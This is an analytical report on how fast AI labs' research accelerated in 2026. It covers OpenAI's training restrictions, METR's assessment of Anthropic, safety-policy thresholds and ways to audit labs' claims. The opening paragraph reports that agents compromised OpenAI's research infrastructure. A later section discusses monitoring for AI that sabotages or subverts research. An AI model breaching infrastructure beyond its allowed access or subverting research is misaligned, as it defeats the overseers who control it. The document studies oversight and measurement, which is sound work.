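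OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 mainly interrupted model training, not researchers' use of agents. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with tighter limits. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold.

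More restrictions followed on 7 August, when OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Astra could now run only in more secure research environments. Over the next week, the GPU allocation for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decline.

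OpenAI gave only percentages, but we can work out the relative amounts of compute from them. The other models' compute rose by 17.2%, which replaced 85% of what Astra-class models lost, so the other models must have started with about 2.9 times as much compute as Astra-class models. The Astra-class share of these workloads therefore fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while total compute fell by about 2%.

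Researchers evidently found other uses for the chips within days, so a rule that restricts one model may do little to reduce a company's total research compute. The figures don't measure how useful the replacement work was. If OpenAI had been dividing its chips sensibly, moving the first few from Astra to other models would have sacrificed little research value, because the least valuable experiments on each would have been about equally useful. Moving more than half of Astra's chips probably stopped some valuable work. The starting point was also unusual, since most of Astra's compute between 20 July and 6 August went to runs meant to test the new safety and security measures.

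The episode is even weaker evidence about AI's contribution to research, because researchers used agents more during the restrictions. In an OpenAI chart that Willison highlighted, the median researcher's daily spending on agents rises from around $150 in July to roughly $600 in late August. Some of that spending may have gone to work on the new security requirements. Research output in those weeks can't show how the laboratory would have done without AI.

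The pause is more relevant to reinforcement learning as a rival cause. If that training drives most of the progress, interrupting it should delay later models' gains, especially in mathematics and coding. But Epoch AI's index rises 14 points a year, so two weeks of lost progress would be about half a point, less than the usual variation between models. The longer hold on the largest run could have a visible effect. To interpret it, outsiders would need to know when the run resumed, what the redirected chips produced in the meantime, and how much compute the new monitoring used. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would use roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors.

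## METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

Outsiders can rarely separate AI's contribution from other causes of faster progress, because laboratories keep most of the necessary data private. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to much of its data, and METR published its assessment on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so readers can only partly check the estimated speedup and can hardly check how much of it was due to AI.

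### What METR could see

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's longer list of the data it reviewed, which also includes measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts of a future model's metrics.

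Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access". Anthropic could still refuse individual requests, though Brinsa reports that METR got more than it had expected. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on test scores from Anthropic. Someone who sees only the scores can easily miss a fault in the testing, such as the bug that limited how much text Anthropic's models could handle until the company fixed it in the spring.

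METR also dated models by when they became available to most Anthropic employees. This puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline and avoids the false bend in the trend that mixing internal and public release dates can create.

### How fast Anthropic's index rose

METR's main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Relatively few results connect the AECI to Epoch AI's public data, so scores on the two indexes aren't directly comparable. Anthropic introduced the AECI with Mythos Preview and published it only as a plot, so a statistical consultant had to read the values off the plot for *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*.

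The table compares METR's estimates of how fast capability has risen since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace.

| Basis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The main estimate means that Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. dprkay gives the newer pace on METR's chart as 29 points a year. Dividing that by 1.9 gives an earlier pace of about 15, close to the 15.5 that Anthropic calculated when it tested Mythos Preview for a break in the trend.

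The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for the choice of which models to include, which can matter a lot with so few models. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the scores alone give little reason to prefer 1.9 to a much smaller or larger number.

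An invented benchmark shows why this assumption matters. Suppose that a model solves every task below its level and none above it. A company's models improve from 50% to 73% in one year and from 88% to 95% in a later year. How much progress the later year represents depends on how many tasks there are at each level of difficulty:

| Distribution of task difficulty | Progress in the later year, relative to the first |
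|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0.3 times |
| Logistic, as in the ECI | About the same |
| Long tail of very hard tasks (a Cauchy distribution) | 4.3 times |

The first and last rows are extreme cases, and METR's alternatives gave results much closer together. But the choice matters most near the top of a benchmark, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

### Why the industry's figure is lower

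METR offers two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Under the first reading, 1.9 would be an overestimate if the scores were too low around October 2025, where the two trend lines meet. The old line would then end too low and the new one would start too low, making the old pace look too slow and the new pace too fast. Anthropic gained about 24 points in the nineteen months before the break, or 15 points a year, and 28.5 points in the year after, which is 1.9 times as fast. If the score at the break should have been four points higher, the old pace was 17.5 points a year and the new one 24.5, an acceleration of 1.4.

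On the second reading, 1.9 could be the better estimate for Anthropic. Other companies' scores may have risen faster than their models' real abilities before October 2025, which would make the industry's earlier progress look faster than it was and its later acceleration look smaller.

The two figures could also both be right, because Anthropic may have nearly doubled its pace while catching up with an industry that sped up less. METR warns that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was 20% faster than the one METR measured, the acceleration would be 1.6 instead of 1.9.

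### Unreleased models and the overall judgement

The unreleased models' scores continue along a steeper line, which makes it harder to believe that capability jumped with Mythos Preview and then went on rising at the old pace. Mowshowitz acknowledges that one could argue for that reading from the public models alone. He reports that including the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in the system card for a Haiku model, to about 1.9.

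Some of the extra points seem to be early versions of other models on the chart, so the extra points provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. dprkay had fitted a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. When dprkay delayed the change of slope until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give the model time to affect research, the later slope was 1.69 times the old one.

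In dprkay's fit, Anthropic's recent Opus models improve by 34.8 points a year and its larger Mythos models by 27 to 29. Opus would soon overtake Mythos if both trends continued, so at least one trend has to change. dprkay suspects that Anthropic is training Opus models on the output of Mythos models. If so, part of the recent Opus improvement comes from catching up with Mythos and is temporary.

METR's overall judgement of "about twice" also draws on evidence that isn't public. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with it. METR said only that a figure near either end of the range from 1.3 to 3 would not surprise it, though Mowshowitz presents the range as a confidence interval. The range is reasonable given how much the AECI estimate changes with the analysis.

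The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how it relates to broader real-world ability. Some news reports have stated the result more broadly. AP (2026), for example, wrote that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company could double its pace on tasks with clear answers while improving much more slowly at deciding what is worth doing.

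### How much METR attributes to AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It also thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

Models released in late 2025 were developed over the preceding months, when researchers had weaker agents. dprkay expects a long delay between a model becoming available and its effect on later models, since researchers have to learn to use it well and training takes time. Mythos Preview can't have caused a break in October 2025, though it could have contributed to progress later in 2026.

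If AI caused little of the original acceleration but most of the current acceleration, its contribution must have grown as other causes faded. Suppose that in late 2025 other causes added 0.5 to an original pace of 1 and AI added 0.3. By October 2026, other causes might add 0.2 and AI 0.8. The total pace would have risen only from 1.8 to 2, too little to see on the chart, while AI's share of the acceleration would have risen from 38% to 80%. METR's single line for the period after October 2025 can't show this shift in share, so attributing the current acceleration mostly to AI requires other evidence.

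Some of that evidence came from interviews. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that staff used to leave some ideas untested because coding each one took a day or two, and that with AI they now test far more. Faster coding could plausibly improve research this way, but the account doesn't show how many of the extra experiments were useful. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI. The twelvefold uplift they reported came from emoji votes in informal Slack polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

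One of the eleven researchers METR quotes gave hiring most of the credit for the acceleration, and another, according to dprkay, called it one of the two biggest factors. dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year. But if it was already growing that fast before October 2025, this growth was part of the earlier trend and can't explain the acceleration. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic a comparable speedup, because a team of ten gets less done per hour than one person working ten times as fast. Her argument is strongest if the acceleration is close to twofold.

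Another quoted researcher, whom METR calls L, favoured a different explanation, which Anthropic redacted. Readers know only that it was a non-AI factor, so they can't compare it with METR's 80% or judge whether its effect is likely to last.

The estimate of AI's effect depends on two uncertain judgements, the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it. The table divides the acceleration between AI and other causes on a logarithmic scale, and uses 50% as the lower bound for AI's share because METR describes that share as a majority.

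| Overall acceleration | From AI, if its share is 50% | From AI, if its share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.41 |

METR's central guesses imply that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, but what it wrote is compatible with anything from a small effect to more than a doubling. METR says the true acceleration could be higher than it estimated, for example because automation may be closer. It gives non-AI factors and the unusually slow historical rate as reasons the acceleration could be lower. Even at the central figure, growth in research compute could account for some of the gain that METR credits to AI, as Tadepalli argues.

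### What AI could not yet do alone

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. The acceleration so far has come mainly from AI helping people. Researchers described "signs of life" in some parts of training, which suggested to them that such autonomous contributions could come soon.

This is compatible with Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August. Claude did that work under human supervision, and a model can lead many smaller projects without being able to take charge of the decisions that matter most to a training run. If METR is right about the cause, a laboratory could double its pace well before it has an independent AI researcher.

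Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The detailed analysis is redacted, so readers can't tell whether METR had good evidence that, for example, experiments won't run short of compute, or only saw no sign of a shortage yet.

### Redactions and conflicts of interest

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on that evidence. Its report includes a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. The missing evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

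The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful to outsiders. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace would require methods to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If methods previously became 2.5 times as efficient each year, they would have to become 10 to 16 times as efficient each year. METR may be able to check for such a large change, but its readers can't.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both significantly uncertain. Publishing all the evidence might therefore still have left much in dispute.

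Anthropic said that it redacted information that could help other developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for the same reason and because the details were commercially sensitive. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. According to Brinsa, METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

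METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and improving capabilities. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. This doesn't directly affect the estimate of acceleration, but it leaves outsiders without an independent account of that division.

Bot Mutiny lists disclosures relevant to METR's independence. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a role at Anthropic and turned down the resulting offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

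It isn't clear whether any pressure from Anthropic would have pushed the estimate up or down. A doubling comes close to a threshold in the company's safety policy, which Anthropic might have wanted to avoid, but it could also impress investors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

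### Who changed their minds

Cotra called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She read it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also considered plausible. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below the 1.7 that METR's central guesses imply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues derived the same figure and moved their forecasts much earlier.

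Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that other people were surprised. He changed his views only slightly, because he thought that the laboratories' statements and the visible pace of progress had already pointed to the same result. He notes that six weeks earlier, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. His argument is a fair criticism of anyone who had ignored those statements, but METR's work added an outside team's examination of the internal data behind such claims.

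In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson wrote that he now expected full automation of AI research much sooner, because AI was already better at research than he had realised and was improving faster. He changed his mind only moderately about whether progress would then keep accelerating with compute held fixed. That depends on a loop in which more capable models supply more research labour, which adds to the total research effort that produces more capable models.

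He thought the first step looked much stronger than before, since a moderate rise in capability had brought a large increase in labour. On the second, he argued that a roughly twofold speedup from labour rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, though compute could still become a bottleneck later. METR's central figures barely support this second claim. If two thirds of progress comes from better methods, an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 requires methods to improve about twice as fast. If labour and compute are equally important, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 limits the speedup from extra labour to twofold, however much labour is added, so the elasticity could not be lower than about 0.5. If the overall acceleration is only 1.3 and AI caused 80% of it, methods need to improve about 1.4 times as fast, and an elasticity slightly above 0.3 would be enough. Extra research compute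 would weaken the argument further.

Davidson adds that people who doubt AI's role can't dismiss the acceleration. If labour didn't increase much, the same research effort must have produced more progress than expected, which strengthens the last step of the loop. He gives reinforcement learning as an example. But one productive discovery may not be followed by another that is equally productive, so a sceptic could accept his point without expecting the next speedup.

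### What the sceptics dispute

nostalgebraist agrees that Anthropic sped up. The break in late 2025 is visible in Epoch AI's public index even without the AECI or any unreleased models, which makes it unlikely that Anthropic's choice of internal benchmarks created it. The dispute is about the cause, which nostalgebraist suspects is the same large-scale reinforcement learning that sped up OpenAI in 2024.

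METR accepts that non-AI factors probably mattered in late 2025, when the trend broke, but holds that AI had become the main cause of the faster progress by October 2026. Its reasons are mostly redacted. METR also argues that the jump at Mythos Preview was not a one-off, because the newer unreleased models kept improving at the faster pace.

That continued improvement is much weaker evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation, because OpenAI's scores also kept rising at their faster pace, along a roughly straight line, long after the 2024 break. If reinforcement learning alone could sustain that, it could also have sustained Anthropic's faster pace for a year. dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning's share of training compute is already too large to double again. If so, the boost from reinforcement learning should soon fade at Anthropic, and a continued fast pace would favour METR's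 explanation.

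## How outsiders can check a laboratory's claims

Few outsiders get the kind of access METR had at Anthropic. Most public information about acceleration comes from the laboratories themselves, which have reasons both to overstate and to understate it.

Fast research attracts investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale as a plan built on recursive self-improvement ("closing the loop") and on the claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Fast research may also attract staff. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, think some companies might publish favourable productivity surveys to help with recruiting and marketing, but warn that companies could also understate automation for fear of government intervention. A company could have another reason to understate it if its safety policy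 calls for costly precautions once research reaches a certain speed.

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had reasons both to overstate and to understate its numbers, because it was preparing to sell shares and was close to a threshold in its own policy. A reader who knows only that a company is biased therefore can't tell which way to correct its numbers. The purpose of the document is a better guide. A company writes a risk report partly to explain why its risks are acceptable. In the risk section of a prospectus, it lists whatever could go wrong, because investors can sue over what it leaves out.

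### What Anthropic's threshold requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. It includes a threshold for automated research, which Anthropic can meet in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. Or AI progress could accelerate dramatically, which requires all of these conditions:

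- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would expect without significant AI contributions to research.
- The pace is also twice the fastest that Anthropic has observed without such contributions over at least three model generations.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to causes such as extra staff or compute.
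- Continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

In Anthropic's example of a doubled pace of progress, compute and the efficiency of methods each normally triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold. If compute still only triples, methods have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years. By Greenblatt's formula, doing that in one year with research compute fixed takes about seven times the labour.

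Version 3.0 of the policy described the threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026, after readers noted that the wording could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity would improve methods only about 1.5 times as fast and, in Anthropic's example, raise the overall pace of progress by about a quarter. A company could therefore have met the threshold for productivity while being far from doubling the pace of progress.

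The current wording still leaves a lot to judgement. Anthropic doesn't name an index for "aggregate capabilities", and nobody can observe how fast those capabilities would have progressed without AI. The baseline could also change. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its speedup in 2025. If so, the faster pace might become the baseline after three model generations, and progress would have to double again from there. But Anthropic also believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend, which would be a reason not to use it as the baseline.

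Anthropic doesn't have to pause development when it meets the threshold. It plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and complete logs of critical development work, which AI systems would search for security threats and suspicious conduct by people or models. It also plans to publish risk reports on this work and have at least one outside expert review them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes a commitment to pursue the relevant goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap, though Anthropic calls the roadmap's goals public targets, not hard commitments. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as controls that even a chief executive couldn't get around, but won't commit to following them alone. Crossing the threshold therefore burdens Anthropic, but much less than stopping development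 would.

### A threshold met on expectation

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared the successive versions of Anthropic's prospectus and found that its account of the threshold changed twice in about two weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic stated |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had missed an acceleration in this way before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
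| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible, because the system card covers one model and the amendment covers Anthropic's research as a whole. The second amendment also removed a sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who followed only those pages would have missed the change.

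Expectations should count because by the time benchmark scores establish a faster trend, the research behind them is months old, and precautions based on the scores will come too late. But outsiders can't check an expectation without seeing the forecast. Anthropic didn't state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept out of the November assessment.

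A company has little reason to trigger its own safety threshold early, so the declaration is some evidence that Anthropic internally forecasts rapid progress. It isn't strong evidence, because warning too much in a prospectus is safer than warning too little, and investors can also read the same sentence as a sign that the company's research is speeding up.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's threshold is based on how much a model helps researchers rather than on the pace of progress. As of March 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, its Preparedness Framework rated a model "High" for self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". That is at most like doubling the research staff, which would speed up overall progress by about a quarter, by the arithmetic above. OpenAI's "High"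 level is therefore much easier to reach than a doubled pace. In OpenAI's November survey, the median answer was that coding agents were already worth about two thirds of an extra colleague for each researcher.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, also as of March, recommended high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. "Significantly" is harder for outsiders to test than a factor of two, but because the threshold depends on what a model could do, a model can reach it before anyone has used it to speed up research.

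Because of these differences, if only one of two companies announces that it has crossed its threshold, that doesn't show which is accelerating more. OpenAI could reach its "High" level even if a chart of its progress showed barely any change in pace.

### Sixteen answers in February

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy were saturated, so the case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

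The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as below 50%, so sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance would have given the same answer as sixteen who saw no chance.

Five employees initially chose something else. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied higher risk, so any corrections were likely to make the model look less capable. Anthropic also told respondents at the start that the survey would help decide whether its next safety level applied,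 and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic still wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, and METR objected that this counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one didn't answer directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and prepared a second version of its review to reflect the correction.

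METR also objected to the reasoning, because progress might accelerate enormously even if AI can't completely replace researchers. AI could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people choose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Evidence from public use takes time to accumulate, and there is none for a model that only the company's staff can use. METR began the review on 6 March and sent Anthropic the final versions on 27 April. By then, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review didn't cover.

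### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, where the central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

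The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but nobody can measure acceleration precisely enough to tell the two apart. On an index that used to rise by 15 points a year, the difference is less than half a point a year, while the standard error of a slope based on eight models released over a year is about 3 points. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Someone who read only the public version could reasonably have thought the figure was 1.3 or 1.5.

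METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. METR's review showed that the public wording made a close and uncertain call look like a definite no, not that Anthropic had hidden a clear crossing.

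### What each kind of access can establish

METR could find the gap in the August report because it saw both versions. Other kinds of access answer other questions.

| What outsiders get | What they can establish | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public models | How fast released models are improving | Everything about unreleased models |
| Company statistics | Whether a chosen activity has increased | The definitions, and what the company left out |
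| The unredacted report | Whether the public version is a fair summary | Whether the underlying figures are right |
| Raw internal records | Whether the company's calculations hold up, and how compute, staff and methods changed | Whether the records are complete and accurate |
| Staff interviews | Which explanations fit, and what the records omit | Employees' candour and memory |
| Unreleased models to test | Whether the company's scores are right | Whether the tests reflect useful research |

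Public models are the only part of this evidence that a company can't withhold without losing customers. Many independent testers can also examine them and check one another's results. But tests of public models can't show why progress sped up, and a company may already be using its most advanced models internally while outsiders are still testing older ones.

Company statistics can mislead even when accurate. OpenAI said it published its September figures to inform debate about how the most capable systems are developing. According to one figure, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported this as more than three days of "research output" for each human day, though OpenAI had counted the agents' running time.

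A reviewer can also have the full report but none of the data behind it. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether Anthropic's argument was coherent, but not whether its measurements were right.

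METR (2026) had somewhat more access when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. It received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed one laboratory employee. It could also use the model and see the model's reasoning for ten working days. It tried the model on a few tasks, including an open-ended research project and a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly.

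Checking all 212 scores would be slow, but a reviewer could check a random sample after the company had submitted them. If a fifth of the scores were wrong, ten random checks would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one error. If only a twentieth were wrong, the chance would be about 40%. Random checks can't reveal a benchmark that the company left off the list, so the reviewer would also need to agree on the list with the company beforehand.

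For its November assessment, METR had far more internal data and could redo the calculations from Anthropic's benchmark scores. But it didn't test the unreleased models, so it couldn't make this kind of check on the scores that most influenced the public estimate.

### Which measures are hard to game

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for tracking automated AI research and its effects. They include tests of AI on research tasks, trials that compare people, AI, and teams of both, and experiments on whether a company's monitoring would catch an AI told to sabotage research. Several metrics track human oversight rather than speed. The table lists the metrics most useful for checking claims about acceleration and ways a company could distort each one.

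| Metric | How it could be distorted | What an outsider could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Staff estimates of productivity | Leading questions, or a choice of enthusiastic respondents | Little, unless an outsider runs the survey |
| AI's role in major decisions | Staff play it down to protect their reputations | Drafts and meeting records |
| How researchers spend their time | Convenient categories | Logs from time-tracking software |
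| What AI may do without approval | Written rules with many exceptions | Records of what agents actually did |
| Number of researchers | Moving people between categories | Payroll and public profiles |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Moving costs between categories | Accounts and tax records |
| How compute is divided between uses | Mislabelled jobs | Logs from the computer clusters |
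| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | A favourable choice of benchmark or old method | Retraining small models |

Metrics that companies already record for other purposes are the hardest to manipulate. A laboratory has to track what it pays its staff and how it allocates its chips, and a false entry would conflict with other records. By contrast, a company can improve a survey result by changing one sentence in the questionnaire.

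But reliable records don't necessarily measure acceleration. Suppose a laboratory spends $4 billion a year on research compute and $1 billion on everything else, so compute is 80% of its research spending. A year later it spends $9 billion on compute and still $1 billion on everything else, which raises the share to 90%. Agents may have taken over much of the work, or the laboratory may have trained a bigger model. A breakdown of how the compute was used would help distinguish these cases. If most of the additional $5 billion went to running agents for staff, automation is the better explanation, though the spending wouldn't show how much the agents discovered.

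The compute needed to reach a fixed score is much closer to what outsiders want to know. In its review of the February report, METR also recommended that Anthropic track the efficiency of its methods and its spending on research inputs, to get earlier warning than staff surveys provide. Chan and colleagues thought that disclosing this metric would be only slightly to moderately sensitive, because leading companies might want to advertise their gains. That was too optimistic in at least one case, since in November Anthropic redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress.

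No single metric would be enough. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could automate almost all research tasks while one remaining human task limits the overall pace. Metrics of automation would then be high even though research had sped up little. If AI took over that last task, progress could speed up dramatically while those metrics barely changed.

### Redactions, vetoes and trade secrets

Anthropic's control over what reviewers publish has varied. It could veto METR's review of the February report and the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. It could edit METR's summary for Mythos 5.1, though METR had to approve the final text. In November it could redact non-public information but couldn't stop METR from disclosing that it had done so.

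Anthropic redacted nothing from the two reviews it could have vetoed, then removed most of the best evidence from the November assessment. METR had seen far more in November, so there was more to redact, and the change doesn't mean that the company became more secretive. A review may have no redactions just because the reviewer learned little that was secret.

An unused veto still matters, because readers never see the reviews that a company blocks. For the February report, Anthropic let METR disclose throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wrote that it wanted future agreements to let companies redact secrets but not veto a whole review.

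Reviewers who need a company's permission to return also have a reason to be lenient, even if they take no payment. Working with several companies reduces this problem. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so losing access to one would not have ended the project. It would also help if someone other than the company's management chose the reviewer. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but hadn't.

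Trade secrets are a harder problem, because rivals may learn what to try from evidence that a new method works. Chan and colleagues note that many leading companies stopped disclosing their pretraining compute in 2024. Outsiders could ask for industry-wide totals, but with only a few companies, these hide little about each one. If three laboratories report a combined figure, each can subtract its own and learn the total for the other two. If one of those two is small, that total is close to the larger one's figure.

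### What companies and governments could require

A company could avoid disputes like the one over 1.97 by specifying in advance which index, baseline pace and treatment of uncertainty it will use to judge whether it has met its threshold. METR's main estimate for Anthropic in November was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This falls just short if the central estimate has to reach 2, but it meets the threshold if the company has to act unless the data rule out a doubling. The second rule is better suited to an early warning, since a false alarm would mostly bring forward security work that Anthropic plans to do anyway.

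Fixed metrics will need replacing as benchmarks saturate and companies learn to train for them. Publishing the old and new metrics together for a while would show whether a change in the trend came from the switch in metrics.

When a company declares that it has met a threshold based on a forecast, it could give the forecast to a reviewer and publish it after the models it covers come out. Rivals would learn little of use by then, and outsiders could see whether the forecast had been reasonable. Anthropic could do this with the forecasts behind its November declaration.

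Governments could collect data that companies won't publish. Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting systems and suggest starting with four metrics: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI subverts research, how compute is divided, and the share of research spending that goes to compute. Officials would need access to some of the underlying logs, because confidential figures can be as misleading as public ones.

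Current law requires much less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A company could do this without measuring how much AI speeds up its research. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute for the systems it covers. This would help outsiders tell how much progress came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods, but it wouldn't show what caused the methods to improve.

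Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favours making the companies' voluntary safety frameworks mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce them. Turning the present thresholds into law would require much more precise wording, because a regulator could hardly penalise a company for misjudging what was "plausible".

Employees can reveal problems that a reviewer wouldn't know to look for. California's act, as passed in 2025, protects staff who work on safety risks if they report a serious danger to the public or a violation of the act. This protection would help most when a laboratory falsifies records or hides results. It would help less with a statement like "not yet by a factor of 2", which was true but left out how close the estimate was to 2.

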